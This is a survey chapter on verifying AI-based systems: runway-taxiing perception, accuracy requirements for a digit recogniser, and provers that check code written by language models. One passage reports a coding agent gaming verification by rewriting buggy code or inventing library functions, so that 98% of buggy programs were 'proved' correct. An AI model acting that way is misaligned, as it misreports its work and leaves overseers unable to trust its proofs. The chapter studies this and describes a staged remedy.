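Plotting the margins against each scene feature revealed several causes of poor performance. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. The cause of its erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to find, because the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

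They then trained new networks on scenes from Scenic, using the same number of images as before:

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the last network still usually strayed several metres at the crossing. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the success rate fell from 82% to 73% after the researchers added pictures of the crossing to an existing training set.

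Fremont and colleagues say that a failure rate of 14% is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is only a prototype. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program, which includes starts at up to 30 degrees from the runway's direction. Smaller starting angles would probably give better figures for the same network. The causes of the failures are more informative than the rates, because real airports have runway crossings and afternoon shadows.

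### A table of errors in place of the network

Simulation can't cover every run. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replace the camera and TaxiNet together with a small probabilistic model. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. For the aircraft's heading, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees, the results were:

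| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centreline. The aircraft starts each step in one of a few positions, the model draws an estimate at random from the tables, the controller reacts to it, and the aircraft moves. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on how many weights the network has.

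The calculation is exact, but it uses tables estimated from a sample of images. The network did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14% (at 95% confidence). The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but could do so only for runs of four steps within their two-hour limit.

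A larger problem is that the model draws a new, independent error at every step. Real errors may persist, since a shadow can stay in view for a whole run. The same problem affects the paper's run-time guard, which rejects doubtful images using rules about the network's internal values. The guard rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the aircraft takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. If the pictures were independent, the probability of such a stop would be about 3 in 100 million, but pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical, so the real probability may be higher.

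Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, deal with part of this problem by making separate tables for bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They analysed two stretches of 20 steps each, starting with at least a 90% chance that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

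| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table is about ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and much too optimistic for a dark one. Watson and colleagues give a rule for longer journeys whose lighting nobody knows in advance. Suppose every kind of stretch fails with probability at most ε and, if it doesn't fail, leaves the aircraft in a condition that meets the assumptions for the next stretch. Then a journey of k stretches fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1%, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%, so useful guarantees for long journeys need a very small ε.

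### Assumptions derived from the aircraft

Error tables describe the network that exists. In Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the researchers start from the safety requirement and calculate what any network in TaxiNet's place would have to do. They use a standard rule called assume-guarantee reasoning:

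- If the estimates satisfy assumption A, the controller and aircraft stay safe.
- The camera and network satisfy A.
- Therefore the whole system stays safe.

A program derives the assumption A without analyzing the network. It starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, marking every estimate that would make an unsafe state unavoidable. The assumption allows all other sequences of estimates. It is the weakest possible assumption, which means that it forbids only what must be forbidden to keep the aircraft safe.

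The resulting requirements are surprisingly tolerant of some wrong answers. In the simplest version, the network chooses among three positions and three headings, which gives nine possible answers. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the centreline and pointing further right, three answers are acceptable: the correct one, "right of the centreline but pointing straight", and "near the centreline but pointing right". All three make the controller turn left, but an ordinary accuracy test would count two of them as errors. According to the paper, the industrial partner was using such rules to help work out requirements for the network.

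The second premise, that the camera and network satisfy A, is the weak point, because proving it would require a model of every picture the camera could take, which the researchers consider infeasible. They suggest using A for testing and training, and as a monitor that checks the network's estimates and stops the aircraft when a sequence of them violates A.

The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, but it can still guarantee safety in the model, because the model aircraft starts at a known point and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the estimates determine its position. A network that always output "on the centreline, pointing straight" would never trigger the monitor, since the model aircraft would keep rolling straight ahead, whereas a real aircraft on a windy taxiway would drift.

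PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor is safe. It also showed that the probability of a violation, and therefore of a stop, approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong an estimate may be in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It must meet two conditions, both for all states in a safe set R:

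- **Conformance:** in every environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the system's next state is also in R.

Together, these conditions keep a system that starts in R inside R forever. In the braking example, a simple contract could require that the estimated distance is never more than 10% above the true one. If the car brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 45 metres, the true distance is then at least 45/1.1, or 40.9 metres, which is enough. If the contract allowed overestimates of up to 15%, the true distance could be as little as 39.1 metres, and the contract would fail the correctness condition.

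Miao and colleagues recount that researchers have used such contracts to verify a lane-keeping system, an automated drone landing, and formation flight. In the lane-keeping work, researchers proved the correctness condition by program analysis, so a car stays in its lane if its network satisfies the contract. They supported the conformance condition only empirically, by comparing the network's estimates with known positions. Watson and colleagues add that a contract gives no measure of safety if the network sometimes violates it, so they prefer probabilities.

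Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse while the car is driving. Their method takes an estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. In the braking example, the car would treat an estimate of 45 metres as 40.9. They tested this on simulated cruise control in varied weather, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. The other 12 failed where the inferred set of states didn't fully conform. The researchers had used a second neural network to learn these sets from data, so confidence in the correction depends partly on that network.

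### Real scenes and fallbacks

All these guarantees depend on a simulator or on measured errors. X-Plane, for example, seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so Fremont and colleagues started their rainy scenes there. Their Scenic program did not include snow on the markings or other aircraft ahead. A failure found in simulation gives engineers a specific problem to investigate on a real runway, but a long series of successes may only mean that the simulator leaves out the difficult cases.

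Measured error rates have a similar weakness, because they apply only to the places and conditions shown in the pictures. Watson and colleagues could separate bright conditions from dark ones because they knew lighting mattered. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes verifying a model whose error probabilities are ranges, then validating that model in the environment where the system will work. This is a sensible addition, though a new airport or season may require new data.

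For such cases, Seshia and colleagues rely on run-time monitors and verified fallbacks. This removes the need to prove that the network works everywhere, as long as the monitor raises the alarm in time and the fallback is safe.

Both conditions can be hard to meet. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one about to touch down can't, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision. At 20 m/s, every tenth of a second spent on monitoring adds 2 metres to the stopping distance. A monitor that reads only the network's output can't react to an obstacle when the network reports an empty road.

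A separate sensor helps with this last problem. The simulated car in the braking study had radar with a range of 30 metres. With the illustrative figures, a car at 20 m/s needs 35 metres to stop, so if the camera network missed the obstacle and the car braked on radar alone, it would still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. At 16 m/s (58 km/h), it needs only 24 metres and could stop more than 5 metres short using radar alone.

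## A digit recogniser and modelling languages for data requirements

The braking and taxiing requirements came from the motion of a vehicle, but people who order a neural network often have nothing similar to start from. They can describe the images it will receive, name the labels and state how often it should be right. Several research groups have designed modelling languages for recording such requirements. Unlike RoboChart's diagrams, most models in these languages have no exact mathematical meaning.

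### An order for zeros and sevens

Jahić, Guelfi and Ries (2023), in *SEMKIS-DSL*, present a language from the University of Luxembourg and try it out on an invented customer, who wants a network that recognises the handwritten digits 0 and 7 in MNIST images. A software engineer interviews the customer and writes two kinds of requirement. The functional ones describe the inputs and outputs: images of 28 × 28 pixels, shades from 0 to 255, a centred white digit on black, and ten output values between 0 and 1. A seven may be curved and may or may not have a bar through it. The non-functional ones set the accuracy. For sevens, the central lines are:

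```
TargetAccuracy tarEcSevenAcc for dataset dstest {
  equivalenceClasses seven
  minAccuracy 99
  maxAccuracy 100
  targetAccuracy 99.9 }
```

An equivalence class is a group of images that should all get the same label. A similar entry for the whole test set has a minimum of 98% and a target of 99.7%, and both entries have high priority. In the accompanying text, the minimum for sevens is 98% instead of 99%. The editor, which the researchers built with Xtext, can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks a specification's grammar, not whether its numbers match the customer's.

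After training, the engineer studies the test results and uses the same language to record the network's "key properties", meaning what it has and hasn't learned. Here the engineer noted an accuracy of 0.9 for sevens, nine misread sevens, a rating of "bad", and a remark that the network often mistook sevens for twos or ones. The engineer compares these entries with the requirements to see what data to add. The researchers generated more images of sevens and retrained the network. They report that it got better at both sevens and twos, which left nines as a candidate for the next round. The cycle repeats until the customer accepts the network.

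The network also misread two zeros. The researchers removed one of them from the data because it didn't look like a zero to them either. Removing a bad image is fair, but they looked at this one only because the network had failed on it. Bad images stay in the data if the network's output happens to match the label, so this kind of cleaning tends to raise the score.

The accuracy for sevens also leaves out other digits that the network mistakes for sevens, as it did with several twos. A network that answered "7" to every image would score 100% on this requirement, and only the overall minimum would rule it out.

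### Steps that people still do by hand

The researchers want programs to turn the requirements into skeletons of a data generator and the network's code. Later, programs would turn the gap between the requirements and the key properties into a second data generator. The researchers describe only informally which entries each program would use. For now, engineers write the generators themselves and compare the requirements with the key properties by eye.

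Model transformations can work well when both the source and the target are exact. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (Daoudi, Alfonso and Cabot, 2025) automatically translates network code between PyTorch and TensorFlow through a common model, and the five translated networks behaved like the originals. A requirement such as "strengthen the recognition of sevens" has no such exact counterpart in code.

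The digit example shows that the language can express one small project, but not that the language helped. An engineer who saw nine misread sevens would probably have added more sevens without it. Jahić and colleagues call scalability the main threat to their approach and plan a study with companies.

Ries, Guelfi and Jahić had earlier tried a more formal approach in *An MDE Method for Improving Deep Learning Dataset Requirements Engineering* (2021). They described a data set in UML diagrams and translated these into Alloy, a formal specification language. A program generates the skeleton of the Alloy text and a formal methods expert completes it. Alloy's solver can then find examples that satisfy the description of a seven, or check that no example counts as two different digits. Another program draws the examples so that the customer can object before anyone collects data. If every seven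 has a bar, for instance, the customer may point out that many people write it without one.

This is a good way to validate a requirement, but the digits in the example consist of at most five straight segments. Real handwriting would require a definition of each digit in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

### What 99% accuracy means

Let n be the number of sevens in the test set and k the number that the network gets right. The requirement is then

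k/n ≥ 0.99

This is precise, and anyone can check it by running the network. But the customer cares about the probability p that the network will correctly read the next seven somebody writes, and the test result k/n only estimates p.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 sevens and the network reads 990 correctly. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for p is

0.99 ± 1.96 · √(0.99 · 0.01 / 1000) = 0.99 ± 0.006

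An exact calculation, which is more reliable this close to 100%, gives 98.2% to 99.5%. The network meets the requirement, but p could easily be below 99%. We could be 95% confident that p is at least 99% only if the network misread no more than four of the 1,000 sevens, a score of at least 99.6%. That threshold is between the listing's minimum and its target.

The requirement should therefore state the size of the test set. If the accuracy of 0.9 and the nine errors in the digit example describe the same test, it contained about 90 sevens. Nine errors in 90 are overwhelming evidence that the network falls short of 99%, whereas nine in 1,000 would have passed. Even a perfect score on 90 sevens would only show, with 95% confidence, that p is above about 96.7%.

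All these calculations assume that the test images are a random sample of what the customer will send. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sevens have a bar and all ten errors are among them. If a customer's staff always write the bar, the network will read only about 90% of their sevens correctly, although it passed a 99% requirement. With SEMKIS-DSL, the engineer can address this by splitting the class into sevens with and without a bar and setting a minimum for each. However, smaller classes give wider intervals. If the network reads 99 of 100 barred sevens correctly, p could be anywhere from 94.6% to almost 100%.

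Neither the score nor the interval rules out any particular mistake. Unlike local robustness, an accuracy requirement covers a whole population of images, but it allows errors anywhere in that population.

### Diagrams that generate code

Engineers who design machines often already use SysML, a general-purpose, UML-based language for modelling systems. *Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) extends it with stereotypes, labels that give a block in a diagram a special meaning and a list of values to fill in. For example, a block with the stereotype "CSV" must have a file path and an encoding.

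Their main example is a weather station. One diagram shows the sensors and the files they produce, and others describe how to convert the dates, merge two files, split the data into training and test sets, and choose an algorithm. A final diagram gives the order of the steps. The second example is a system that compares photographs of a 3D print with the intended shape and cancels the job if they differ too much.

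Raedler, Rupp and colleagues (2023) did build the transformation, which they describe in *Code Generation for Machine Learning using Model-Driven Engineering and SysML*. Their program goes through the steps in order, looks up a Python template for each stereotype, fills in the values from the diagram and writes a runnable notebook. Engineers can add a new kind of step by writing a template and a few lines of configuration, without changing the generator.

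These models mostly describe how to build a predictor, not how good it must be. The weather model includes a step that calculates the average error, but the description of the example sets no limit on this error. The diagrams also don't fully specify the construction. For instance, a block's output depends on what the programmer puts into the template, so two programmers could implement the same diagram differently.

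Six computer scientists and six mechanical engineers tested the method. After a ten-minute introduction, they explained a diagram, changed a file type and added a processing step. They completed most of the subtasks and gave the method average usability scores of 71 to 77 out of 100. The researchers conclude that the diagrams can help people from different fields communicate. They also caution that the scores may partly reflect the diagram editor, and that many participants probably knew too little about data science to model their own application.

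### Rules for a house with cameras

Gomez-Vazquez and Cabot (2025), in *Towards a DSL to Formalize Multimodal Requirements*, present MERLAN, a language for systems that react to images, sound and text. Their example is a home security agent. An engineer first lists the things it can recognise, such as smoke, a car or an empty house, and then combines them into conditions. The condition for raising the alarm is roughly

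fire (0.5) or [empty house (0.3) and (at least one man (0.7) or at least one car (0.7))]

where each number is the minimum confidence the recognition software must report. A prototype translates such conditions into Python code for an agent, and a developer adds what the agent should do when one of them holds.

The detections are inexact, even though the logic around them is exact. A network that gives a confidence of 0.7 isn't necessarily right 70% of the time, and the specification doesn't limit how often the network may miss a fire.

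In ordinary language, the example's rule is about "some persons", but the formal version adds the attribute "male", which the paper includes to show how attributes work. Taken literally, the formal rule doesn't set off the alarm when a woman breaks into the empty house on foot. Anyone who reads the condition can spot this mismatch, which would be harder to find in a program or in a network's weights.

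A less obvious problem is that the software may stop classifying the house as empty once a burglar is inside, which would make the condition fail just when it matters. Gomez-Vazquez and Cabot leave user trials, rules about time and automatic checks for conflicting conditions to future work.

### Test images generated from sentences

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) produce tests from written requirements. Each requirement has the form "if precondition, then the network shall postcondition". For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, then the network shall not accelerate. This requirement is based on a Virginia traffic law against following too closely.

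The requirement is deliberately weaker than the law, so that any violation of it should also break the law. This is true only at higher speeds. The state's driving manual uses a gap of two to four seconds, and below 5 m/s (18 km/h) a car covers less than 10 metres in two seconds. A car that pulls away in a slow queue could therefore violate the requirement while keeping a legal distance. A single camera image doesn't show the speed, so the precondition can't easily include it.

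The method has three steps:

1. Label the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane". Depending on the data, the labels come from a map of the objects in the scene, from measurements of a digit's shape, or from a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions.
2. Select the training images that match a precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a large image generator. This takes about 50 to 80 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.
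3. Generate new images from the precondition, run the network on them, and check each output against the postcondition.

Without the second step, Flux produced road scenes with oncoming cars in the wrong place and a shifting camera angle. With it, 91.9% of the images matched their precondition, according to classifiers the researchers had trained to recognise the glossary terms.

The researchers wrote 23 requirements for four data sets. For 19 of them, they generated 1,000 images per requirement and repeated this ten times. The networks violated 17 of the 19. Some of the results were:

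| If the image shows | the network shall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a very thick 7 | answer "7" | more than 10% of images failed |
| a red or yellow light for the car's lane | decelerate | very many failed |
| a green light and no vehicle within 10 m ahead | accelerate | about 11% failed |
| an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs | name some kind of bird | at least 93.7% passed, for each of three networks |

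The classifier in the first row classifies 99.49% of the MNIST test images correctly, so it would meet the Luxembourg customer's overall minimum, yet it is clearly weak on thick sevens. Such sevens are rare in the data, so they hardly affect the overall accuracy.

The requirement in the second row was partly at fault. Many of the failing images showed a red light so far down the road that a driver would have no reason to brake yet. The researchers suggest adding a distance, such as 25 metres, to the requirement.

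Faulty images caused the failures in the third row. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures, and every one showed a car within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. When they retrained the generator without pictures of cars 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one image in 1,000 failed, and that one didn't match the precondition either.

Mozumder and colleagues report false-positive rates below 11.5%, but they calculate these as a share of all tests rather than of failures. Every failure in the sample they inspected for the green-light requirement was a false positive. Developers who use the method will still have to look at the failing images.

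Two driving requirements had no failures in 10,000 images each. This puts the failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for images like the generated ones. The generator learns from the same kind of data as the network, and the researchers show that its images vary in much the same way as that data, so it is unlikely to produce a snow-covered road if the training data has none.

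### How much evidence there is

Of the 18 approaches reviewed by Rädler and colleagues, only five help to describe a project's purpose or requirements, and only six include measures of success. Fifteen come with some kind of evaluation. Rädler also developed the SysML method. Rädler and colleagues don't count trials in industry, but they note that few of the papers mention user studies. Their last search was in February 2024, before MERLAN and RBT4DNN appeared. A parallel review by Naveed and colleagues selected 46 studies, including some of the same ones.

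Supporters of these languages expect three main benefits: people from different fields get a shared vocabulary, domain experts can object before anyone pays for data, and every test can be traced to the sentence it came from, which certification authorities want. The SysML study gives modest support for the first benefit. The drawings of sevens and the "male" attribute make the second plausible, though nobody measured how many errors such checks prevent. RBT4DNN provides the third, and its results are the strongest evidence in this group because the researchers tested the requirements on thousands of images and found faults in both networks and requirements.

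The drawbacks are easier to see. Somebody has to define the stereotypes or the glossary, and the SysML researchers admit that ordinary programming may be faster. When a machine or file format changes, the models need updating too. Rädler and colleagues add that AI developers tend to edit the generated Python directly, so the model no longer describes the program.

None of these languages guarantees how a network will behave, but their requirements could be more exact about what a test establishes. SEMKIS-DSL already has fields for the data set and the minimum accuracy. Adding fields for the population of images, the number of test images and the confidence level would turn "99% on sevens" into a claim about the sevens that the customer's staff will write.

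## Software written by language models and checked by proof

A requirement such as "99% accuracy on sevens" describes the network itself. Another approach is to prove properties of the network's output instead of the network. This suits language models that write software, because a program has an exact meaning regardless of what wrote it. An incorrect program does little harm as long as a prover rejects it.

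FORGE, a pipeline that Wei and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept the generated code with little review. A language model writes a controller in Java from a list of requirements. Model transformations then extract formal models from the Java, and three provers check them. Each failure goes back to the language model as a correction prompt, and the developer never has to read the formal models.

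### One transition through the pipeline

The smallest of the three case studies is SRanger, a ground robot with three modes: Moving, Turning and Final. It drives forward, turns on the spot when an obstacle is closer than some threshold, and stops for good on command. In simplified form, the Java for leaving the Moving mode could look like this:

```
boolean obstacleNear = distance < threshold;

if (mode == Mode.MOVING) {
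  if (event instanceof EndTask) {
    mode = Mode.FINAL;
  } else if (obstacleNear) {
    mode = Mode.TURNING;
  }
}
```

The language model must write Java in a restricted style, because the transformation handles only certain patterns. Each controller must have a single method with two levels of if-else, the outer one for the current mode and the inner one for the possible transitions in order of priority. The model also can't use lambdas, streams and several other common features. Safety engineers already accept similar restrictions, such as those in the MISRA C guidelines.

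From the inner branch, the transformation extracts the transition

Moving → Turning, if distance < threshold

and adds it to a state machine in RoboChart, the diagram language used for the Segway. FORGE then generates a separate input for each prover.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks each transition against a contract. Here, if the robot was moving and an obstacle was near, the contract requires it to be turning afterwards. The code above breaks the contract because the robot goes to Final if the "end task" command arrives while an obstacle is near. Wei and colleagues describe this kind of conflict with a higher-priority branch as the typical Dafny failure. The correction prompt contains an instruction to tie the transition to its own event, such as a new obstacle reading, so that the two cases can't coincide.

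FDR explores the states of the CSP version. If the Java had no branch for leaving Turning, FDR would report a deadlock and the events that lead to it. Dafny would report no error, because it has no contract for a transition that doesn't exist. FDR also finds cycles in which the controller keeps switching modes without waiting for any event.

Isabelle proves that every update preserves the controller's invariants and that every state has an operation that covers it. In another case study, the Chemical Detector, the Final mode was empty. Isabelle rejected this, although Dafny and FDR accepted it, so the language model had to add a do-nothing step on each clock tick. Wei and colleagues use this case to show that the provers complement each other. But they also call the original behaviour benign, so the change allowed the Isabelle proof to succeed without making the robot safer.

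| Defect | Dafny | FDR | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition breaks its contract | caught | missed | missed |
| Mode that responds to no event | missed | caught | missed |
| Endless cycle of internal steps | missed | caught | missed |
| State that no operation covers | missed | missed | caught |
| Broken invariant | missed | missed | caught |
| Nothing to prove | missed | missed | missed |

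The problem in the last row occurred in FORGE, whose templates originally generated some trivially true conditions, including an invariant that consisted only of the word "True". Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added a separate audit that looks for such conditions.

### Runs with and without the provers

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | ground robot | safety controller for an underwater vehicle | robot that looks for the source of a gas leak |
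| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Controllers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Full loop: successful runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounds needed | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Single pass: successful runs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Loop without prover feedback: successful runs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A run succeeded if all three provers accepted the result and the audit found nothing. All 15 runs with the full loop succeeded, but none of the 30 single-pass generations did. Every run used Claude Opus 4.8. A run of the full loop took about 1 to 15 minutes, excluding the time spent writing code.

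The 0 of 30 result is less dramatic than it sounds. All ten single-pass drafts for the Chemical Detector failed to compile as Java, a problem any coding assistant would notice and fix without a prover. All ten SRanger drafts had the same clash between a clock's name and a reserved word.

The runs without prover feedback are a better test. The language model still received compiler errors and extraction problems in these runs, and it corrected the code until none remained. All 15 results then failed in at least one prover. Six failed only in Dafny, two failed only in Isabelle, and none failed only in FDR.

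### What FORGE's proofs are about

Wei and colleagues took the three systems from other people's published work, but they wrote the structured requirements themselves, which they call a non-trivial effort. The experiments therefore start after much of the difficult work is done. All three systems are also the kind of reactive controller that RoboChart was designed for.

The proofs concern the extracted models, so they apply to the Java only if the extraction preserves its meaning. FORGE can trace each part of a model to a line of Java, and the same Java always produces the same model, but neither fact proves that the model and the Java behave alike. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review.

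Another limit is that FORGE generates the contracts from the Java code, not from the requirements. If the language model had written "distance > threshold" by mistake, the contract would contain the same mistake, and all three provers would probably accept a robot that turns only when the road is clear. A coverage check links each requirement to code, but Wei and colleagues note that it catches missing implementations, not incorrect ones. The proofs are useful evidence that the controller is consistent and won't get stuck, but to show that it meets the requirements, someone has to translate the requirements themselves into a formal specification.

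### From a request to a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this translation intent formalisation and proposes that language models do it. The specification can be anything from a few tests to a complete model in a domain-specific language. Even a short request can be ambiguous, and only the user knows which meaning is right. For example, "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

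A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user to approve or reject a possible output for such an input. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the approach is sensible because people can judge an example more easily than a formula.

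In *DSL or Code?*, Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues (2026) had language models turn descriptions of planning problems into complete mathematical models. They worked with Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company. In one example, the problem is to decide how much of each product to make with a limited budget and stock. The language model writes the problem either in AMPL, a domain-specific language for optimisation, or in Python, and a solver computes the best plan. If the solver reports an error, the language model tries again, up to five times.

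Wei and colleagues chose Java partly because language models have seen little RoboChart in training. The Kinaxis study suggests that language models don't always do worse in a less familiar language. In the best setup, 94.7% of the AMPL models for 60 public problems ran, compared with 79.8% of the Python programs. For six problems from Kinaxis, the rate was 80% for both. However, AMPL closely resembles textbook mathematics, which language models have seen plenty of in training.

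Only 65% of the AMPL models that ran on the public problems gave exactly the known answer, compared with 79% on the Kinaxis problems. About a third of all attempts on the public problems ran without an error but gave a different answer. The solver can report a syntax error or an impossible set of constraints, but it cannot detect that the language model misread the problem. These results come from o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best language models.

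### How a proved program can still be wrong

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification is

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it. Adding the requirement that every number in the input appear in the output, and vice versa, rules out that program but still allows the output [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3]. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists.

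Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification written by GPT-4 for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

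A program can be proved to return the correct output and still use too much time or memory. *AxDafny* (2026) reports on a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming tasks. The proofs did not cover resource use, and when the researchers translated the programs into Python and ran the original tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory.

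Some proofs establish very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing pipeline in which a language model writes Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs solved the problems. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the pipeline's prompt never asked for postconditions. The mistake is to report the 99.1% as the share of programs that are correct.

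A proof can also be about a different program from the one the model was given. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026), a coding agent had to translate short Python programs into Dafny and prove that they met their specifications. Half of the 206 programs had a known bug. With no restrictions, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the code, and in 35% it had changed the meaning of the specification by inventing its own library functions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) similarly warns that existing methods for generating specifications don't check whether the model has silently altered the code to fit.

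Lahiri's remedy is to split the work into stages:

1. The language model defines the library functions and preconditions in Dafny before it sees the property to prove.
2. It translates the program and has to quote the original Python next to each translated line.
3. It translates the specification.
4. It searches for a proof and may add intermediate steps, but a program checks that it hasn't changed anything from the earlier stages.

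The system also tries to prove the program wrong by finding an input that violates the specification. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of these verdicts (92%) were right. A language model that judged the programs directly got 72% of them right and rejected more than half of the correct ones. The staged method's verdicts are much more reliable, but it reaches no verdict on more than a third of these very short programs.

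Most of the wrong verdicts came from preconditions. In two cases, the translation assumed a list of whole numbers, but the bug appeared only with fractions. Another wrong verdict involved a buggy program that returned the largest number in a list plus one. The specification required the result to equal Python's `max`. Dafny needed a definition of `max`, and the language model wrote one by copying the buggy program's loop, including the error, so the program satisfied its specification.

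In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using 1,403 C programs, 903 of them incorrect. They had language models write a specification from each program and its requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail on an incorrect program, but some incorrect programs passed because the specification was too weak or described the code's actual behavior instead of the required behavior. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program was correct than a method that reasons about the program in ordinary language.

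### How well AI systems now write proofs

Writing the proof used to be the main obstacle. The DafnyBench benchmark tests whether a model can restore missing hints so that Dafny accepts a program. The best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Progress since then has been faster. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 1,007 Rust programming problems with expert-reviewed specifications. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5, the best model at the time, wrote correct code for 92% of the problems it was tested on, an adequate specification for 48% and a valid proof for 14%. It produced all three together for only 5%.

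By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had a proof for every problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. But in the benchmark's original format, Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, 18 of them on the first attempt.

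All the VeriContest proofs started from specifications that people had already checked. Results are much weaker when the language model has to write the specification too. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline that writes the specification, program and proof from the problem description, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, it produced 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of these (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. Newer models would probably do better, but a prover can't determine whether a specification matches what the user wanted.

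### Advice and other open-ended outputs

SRanger's controller has three modes and seven transitions, and once a language model has written it, the robot runs without the model. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job or have an operation gets the model's output directly. Each answer is new, and there is no finished program to check in advance.

Engineers can still prove some things about such a system. For instance, ordinary code around the language model could block any answer that recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, provided it can reliably recognise drug names and doses in the text. A system that refuses every question would also satisfy this requirement, as would one that recommends the wrong drug at a safe dose. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline that sorts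 requirements by whether a model checker can verify them and translates only the verifiable ones. Most of what people care about in advice, such as whether the recommended drug is the right one, would not be translated.

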